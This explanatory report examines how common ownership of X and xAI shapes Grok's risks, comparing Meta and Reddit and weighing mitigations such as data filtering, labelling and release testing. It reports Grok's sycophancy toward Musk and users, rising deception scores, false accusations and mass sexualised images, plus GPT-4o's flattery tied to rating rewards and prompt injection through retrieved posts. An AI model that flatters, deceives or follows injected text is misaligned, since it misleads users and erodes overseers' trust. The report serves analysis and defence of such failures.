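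It is not known whether xAI has used time spent as a reward in training. Suppose, as an invented example, that it did, and that each answer earned up to 1 point for accuracy plus 0.01 points for every second the user stayed. A correct answer about the bridge that scores 0.9 for accuracy and keeps the user for 20 seconds would earn 1.1 points. A dramatic answer about the crack that scores 0.7 for accuracy but keeps the user for 60 seconds would earn 1.3. Training would then favour the dramatic answer, even though nobody had asked for a less accurate assistant.

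The Post also describes pressure to attract users with sexual material. Former employees said that xAI had at first told staff to skip such content when reviewing Grok's outputs, but relaxed this rule by summer 2025. In December, xAI added Grok's image-editing tools to X, allowing anyone with an account to edit a photograph of a real person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

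Daily downloads of Grok were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. The scandal coincided with growth, but this doesn't show that xAI planned it. According to Knobloch in *Media report*, X called the images isolated cases and said it had fixed a failure in its safeguards. Musk said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that he knew of no naked images of minors.

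Common ownership made these images much easier to spread, because people could create and publish them in the same place. But it did not ensure good coordination. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams had warned managers about the tools but found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. X even briefly suspended the @grok account in August 2025, which Musk called "just a dumb error".

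### Meta has the same structure

Meta is the closest comparison, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes. The model card for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI among the training data, but does not give their share. xAI likewise trains on X posts without disclosing how much they contribute.

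Llama 3, a year earlier, was trained without Meta user data, according to its model card. Comparing it with Llama 4 can't isolate the effect of the Facebook and Instagram posts, because Llama 4 also had a new design and a larger, different mix of data. Nobody appears to have measured that effect separately.

Meta also adjusted its model's politics. When it launched Llama 4, it said that leading models had historically leaned left, and that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3 and at a rate comparable to Grok's. It also reported fewer refusals on contested subjects. Meta presented these changes as a reduction in bias, as xAI does with its own. Wanting to move a model away from the left therefore doesn't by itself distinguish the two companies.

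There is no public record of Meta AI looking up Zuckerberg's opinions or repeatedly praising his physique. This suggests that joint ownership doesn't inevitably produce such behaviour, and that Musk's personal involvement and xAI's weak controls explain much of what happened with Grok. But the comparison is less favourable to Meta than it seems, because outsiders would have struggled to find an instruction like xAI's February line in Meta's hosted service. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that Meta did not disclose the prompt for that service, although people could run its openly released models with any prompt they liked.

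Meta has also faced the engagement problem. Reuters reported in August 2025 that internal guidelines had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

An assistant can develop similar faults even if its owner doesn't run a social network. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

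### Reddit sells its posts to other companies

Google and OpenAI both signed deals in 2024 to use Reddit's posts. Reuters reported that Google's deal was worth about $60 million a year. Both companies can train on Reddit's posts or retrieve them without controlling the site, so these deals separate the effects of using a platform's data from the effects of owning the platform.

Bad posts also cause trouble when the platform and the model have different owners. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, advice that people traced to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, Reddit text moved a model's political scores more than news did, and this effect didn't depend on who owned Reddit. Someone who plants false claims on Reddit might reach several companies' assistants at once.

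A licence gives the buyer much less power over the source than ownership does. Google can't rewrite Reddit's moderation rules when it dislikes an answer from Gemini, and Reddit can sell the same posts to a competitor. Reddit also has commercial reasons to restrict access, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had taken posts without a licence. But Reddit has no assistant comparable to xAI's to protect, so it gains from having several buyers.

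### Which risks depend on common ownership

Toxic text, false posts, machine-written content and planted material can affect any developer that uses social media data. A developer can also write a biased system prompt or reward flattery without owning a platform. The February and May instructions did not require owning X, and neither did most of the shifts that the Times measured. Even the searches for Musk's views depended only partly on X.

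X bans other developers from training large models on its posts. This benefits xAI, whether or not X imposed the ban for that reason.

Distribution also depends heavily on ownership. An independent developer with a politically slanted model has to persuade people to use it, whereas xAI can place @grok beneath posts they already read. When Musk dislikes a reply there, he can complain to his followers and have the company change the bot. The same people may then see the new answer in the next thread. The cases from 2025 document each step, but researchers have not measured how much the process changed users' opinions.

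Common ownership can speed up the response when something goes wrong. X and xAI could suspend a network of fake accounts and remove its posts from Grok's search results on the same day, while an AI company that only licensed X's data would have to ask X for help.

Common ownership can also make it harder for outsiders to check the owner's decisions. To find out whether a change in X's ranking later changed Grok, they would need both X's records and details of Grok's training. Reddit and Google are separate companies, so a researcher refused by one might still learn something from the other, whereas the owner of X and Grok can refuse both requests.

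## Which measures would reduce the risks, and at what cost?

Several of the cheapest measures apply when Grok answers a question. xAI could count copies of a post only once, leave out @grok's own replies, and have Grok flag claims that nobody outside X has confirmed. Filtering the training data is also cheap and can remove most of the outright hate, but a model trained on filtered data can still repeat a false post that it retrieves. Labelling bad text may work better than deleting it. xAI says that it filters its data, trains Grok to rank some instructions above others and monitors @grok's replies, but it has published little evidence of how well these measures work on X.

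### Filtering before training

Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 percent of X's 350 million daily posts are hateful, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the rest.

| | Hateful posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 3.5 million | 346.5 million |
| Removed | 3.15 million | 6.93 million |
| Kept | 350,000 | 339.57 million |

About 69 percent of the removed posts are harmless. That would be terrible for moderation but is tolerable for training data, because the hateful share falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent and the developer loses only 2 percent of the harmless posts.

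Real filters do worse than this invented classifier, which catches 90 percent of hateful posts by flagging 2.9 percent of all posts. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues studied had to flag 3.2 percent of tweets to catch half of the hateful ones. And if only 0.29 percent of posts were hateful, the rate they measured, 88 percent of the posts the invented classifier removed would be harmless. Harmless posts by people describing abuse and by speakers of minority dialects would be removed more often than others.

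Human review is worth paying for in moderation, because a false alarm takes down someone's post. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people check the worst ones. Preventing 80 percent of exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue. Grok would then have fewer hateful posts to retrieve, though reviewers would concentrate on popular posts and leave many obscure ones up.

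The best evidence for filtering training data comes from a different subject, biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep related knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their two-stage filter used a keyword list to clear more than 90 percent of documents and a small classifier to check the rest. This took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, did as well as before on unrelated tests, and resisted relearning it from 300 million tokens of related text.

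But they could use the same information when it appeared in their input. Similarly, deleting a rumour from Grok's training data would not stop Grok from using a copy that a search returns.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, but doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive. It may even need some abusive text in its training data to learn to avoid abuse, as Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment suggested.

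A developer could remove less data by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse questions on the filtered subject, while document filtering made it harder. Token filtering is less promising for toxicity, because toxic posts share most of their words with harmless ones.

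A developer can try to predict the damage from fine-tuning data, such as conversations with @grok, using methods such as persona vectors. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In all four models tested, removing the examples its method flagged led to less misalignment than removing none or removing a random half. An ordinary classifier did equally well on one of the models.

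SpaceXAI doesn't define the "safety" filtering it reports for Grok's data. It mentions keyword rules and classifiers only for content that may be illegal, which would leave most hateful posts in place in countries where they are legal.

### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that training only on the safest text made a model less safe. They pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave them all safety training, after which the models complied with very few harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above it.

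| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus riskier text, rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning labels on harmful text | about 8% |

The warning label is a marker that the researchers scattered through harmful passages. While the trained model writes, software can check how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation and discard the half where it is most likely. This takes extra computation for every answer. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning worked much less well, leaving the rate at about 30 percent.

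The maths result is relevant to Grok because xAI repeatedly trains its models further, often on coding and engineering. The next round of training may weaken safety training that seemed sound at release.

These models are tiny by current standards, though. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models from the same project did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing examples of bad behaviour could still get past the filtered models' safeguards.

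Labels had mixed results in Li and colleagues' tests too. They trained one model with a sentence before each passage saying whether it was toxic, and another on clean text without labels. On one set of prompts, the model trained with labels scored 19.0 for toxicity and the other scored 41.4. On another set, the scores were 30.1 and 31.2.

Developers can also label training text by source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training a model on text tagged with the website it came from. After training, putting Wikipedia's address at the start of the input made the model's writing less toxic. At least one released model, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained on text labeled by type, language, subject and source.

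Detailed labels may even save money. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Broad labels made no noticeable difference.

xAI could label the Harbour Street post as an unconfirmed report and attach any Community Note. Grok might then learn how rumours spread without absorbing each one as fact. This is speculative, because the experiments labelled websites and harmful text rather than false claims. xAI's EU summary doesn't mention labels of this kind.

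Adding good examples is another alternative to deletion, and it worked better than deletion in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

### What only the owner can see

X has complete records of account ages, login patterns and past penalties. Someone who collects posts from outside can see only part of this.

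In the filtering example, 31 percent of the flagged posts are hateful, so the odds that a flagged post is hateful are about 0.45 to 1. Suppose past penalties for hate are five times as common among people whose flagged posts are hateful as among people whose flagged posts are harmless. A flagged post by someone with such a penalty then has odds of about 2.25 to 1, or a 69 percent chance of being hateful. xAI could delete those posts and keep more of the doubtful ones from people with clean records.

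Login patterns can reveal that 15 accounts discussing a village playing field belong to one person. xAI could then count them as a single source in training and live search.

X also knows which posts @grok wrote, so it can remove them and any word-for-word copies from the training data without an AI detector. It would still need a detector for paraphrases and for posts written with other chatbots. According to Snoswell, Musk has said that xAI removes text generated by language models from Grok's training data. He presumably meant only text that xAI collects, since the company deliberately trains on some of Grok's output.

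These records can also mislead, because weak enforcement leaves many hateful accounts with clean records and X's purges have caught innocent accounts. Using login data to choose training text would also raise privacy concerns. xAI mentions only one of these types of record in its EU summary, users' choices to opt out.

### Rewriting the corpus

Musk announced a much more ambitious plan on 20 June 2025. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he wanted Grok 3.5, which he suggested renaming Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would retrain it on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* quotes his complaint that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

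xAI has since reported using synthetic data from Grok 4.3 and other models, partly to fill gaps where specialised data is scarce. That is common practice and falls far short of rewriting everything. Its EU summary doesn't mention a rewritten corpus.

Rewriting lowered the success rate of harmful requests in Maini and colleagues' experiment, and it can keep information that a filter would throw away. In one of their examples, a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The conversation adds moral context that the page lacked, but it opens with "a postcard from a long time ago", leaving out the town and the year.

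Losing such details matters less if the original stays in the corpus. Musk seems to have planned to train on the corrected version instead, so the corpus would lose whatever Grok left out.

The main objection is that Grok would decide what counts as an error. Its judgments would shape its successor's training data, and consistent mistakes don't cancel out as random ones can. Anyone can check Grokipedia for slant by comparing it with Wikipedia, but outsiders couldn't check a private training corpus this way.

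Checking the rewritten text would be very difficult. If Grok introduced one mistake in every 100,000 tokens, a rewritten corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 100 million new mistakes. Rewriting also would not reliably remove what attackers had planted, as Graf and colleagues' test showed.

Still, rewriting training data may not reliably change what a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology documents to include deliberate errors, then added the documents to the last stage of a model's pre-training. This did little to suppress the correct knowledge. They suspect the errors had little effect because they were invented separately for each document and weren't consistent with each other. Grok's errors might be more consistent, and so might have more effect.

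### When Grok answers

Changes to live search can help immediately, without retraining. The simplest is to stop treating copies as independent evidence.

In the Harbour Street bridge example, the three reports of a crack raise even odds to 27 to 1 if they are independent, but only to 3 to 1 if two of them copied the first. The council then announces a routine inspection, which it is 20 times as likely to do if there is no crack. If the software treats all three reports as independent, the odds of a crack fall to 27 to 20, so a crack still looks slightly more likely than not. If it recognises the copies, the odds fall to 3 to 20, or a 13 percent chance of a crack.

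Weighting sources also gives power to whoever sets the weights. Grok's system prompt has already included crude rules of this kind. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI said was done without permission. That July, xAI itself added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. A better rule would weight sources by whether they saw the event, have official records or merely copied someone else, regardless of which side the claim helps.

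xAI could also require confirmation from outside X before Grok states a claim as fact. This would probably have stopped Grok from naming the wrong man after Charlie Kirk's killing. But at 8:20 it would also stop Grok from confirming that Harbour Street bridge was closed, which was true and useful. A sensible compromise would be to let Grok report an unconfirmed closure, clearly labelled, but never an unconfirmed accusation against a named person.

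Outside confirmation can also fail. Propagandists can publish a story on dozens of websites, and accurate news reports helped mislead @grok about a fake video from Tel Aviv.

Excluding @grok's own posts from its search results costs little, except when someone asks what @grok said earlier.

A post may still contain instructions that the model could follow. Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and retrieved text has no authority. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), its policy on serious risks, says the company trains its models to obey such a hierarchy and tests them against prompt injection.

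SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that the model complied with 0.73 percent of harmful requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards. The tricks appeared in the user's message or the system prompt, so the figure doesn't show how Grok handles a command hidden in a retrieved post. An instruction hierarchy also can't help when the bad instruction comes from its top level, as in July 2025, when xAI's own code included an instruction for @grok to match the tone of the thread.

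xAI's framework doesn't discuss source weighting, outside confirmation or excluding @grok's posts. It is mostly about weapons and loss of control, so @grok may have some of these safeguards anyway.

### Testing after release

A developer can run the same questions on every new version to catch changes in accuracy, politics or tone. xAI does some of this before release. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI's sycophancy score, which measures how readily a model agrees with users who are wrong, rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to between 0.19 and 0.23 for Grok 4.1, depending on the mode. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the deception rate rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.49.

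xAI released Grok 4.1 anyway, and within days @grok was praising Musk's physique. A test only helps if a bad result can delay a release. In the framework it updated that December, xAI set its limit for dishonesty on MASK at less than one in two, which even 0.49 would satisfy.

For Grok 4.5, xAI reported an "epistemic bias" rate of 20.4 percent, which counts answers that favour one side of a contentious issue or express an opinion where Grok should stay neutral. xAI called the bias "contained" but gave no figures for other models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives no bias figure, but reports that Grok 4.6 made unsupported claims in 1.7 percent of responses, up from 0.98 percent for Grok 4.5.

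The two cards report sycophancy rates of only 0.01 and 0.04 percent, but xAI's test measures whether the model abandons a correct answer. A model could pass it and still flatter users by agreeing with them about abortion or immigration. Timoneda found that the slightly older Grok 4.3 readily moved towards its users' political views.

OpenAI also tests its models on real conversations. It told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed detectable political bias. That figure isn't comparable with Grok's 20.4 percent, because xAI's test concentrates on contentious questions. Regular samples of real replies would be especially useful for @grok, because its replies depend on the threads around them and Grok 4.6 wasn't available on X when xAI published its results.

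Small tests can miss rare failures. If a model gives no bad answers to 300 representative prompts, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the model's failure rate is below about 1 percent. @grok was posting 310,000 replies a day in autumn 2025, so a rate just under 1 percent would mean about 3,000 bad replies a day.

xAI says it monitors public interactions with Grok on X and responds rapidly to problems. This can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, but only after they have affected someone. xAI dated the framework containing this statement 30 December 2025, one day into the period when Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images.

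Publishing prompt changes costs almost nothing, although it may help people who want to bait the bot. xAI already publishes its prompts, but with gaps. An automatic public record of every instruction @grok receives, with the time of each change, would make it harder to leave anything out.

Outsiders can already test @grok's replies. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered the @grok account as well as Grok's app and website, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Finding the cause of a fault requires more access. xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to test the model's hacking abilities, so it could give similar access to auditors studying Grok's politics or its use of X posts.

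Auditors could run such an audit for about $80,000 in computing by training two models, one with X posts and one without, and comparing them. This estimate assumes models the size of Tice and colleagues', whose pre-training runs each took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The auditors would need xAI's data and filtering rules, which they could examine under a confidentiality agreement. The models would be much smaller than Grok, but the comparison would measure the effect of X posts directly.
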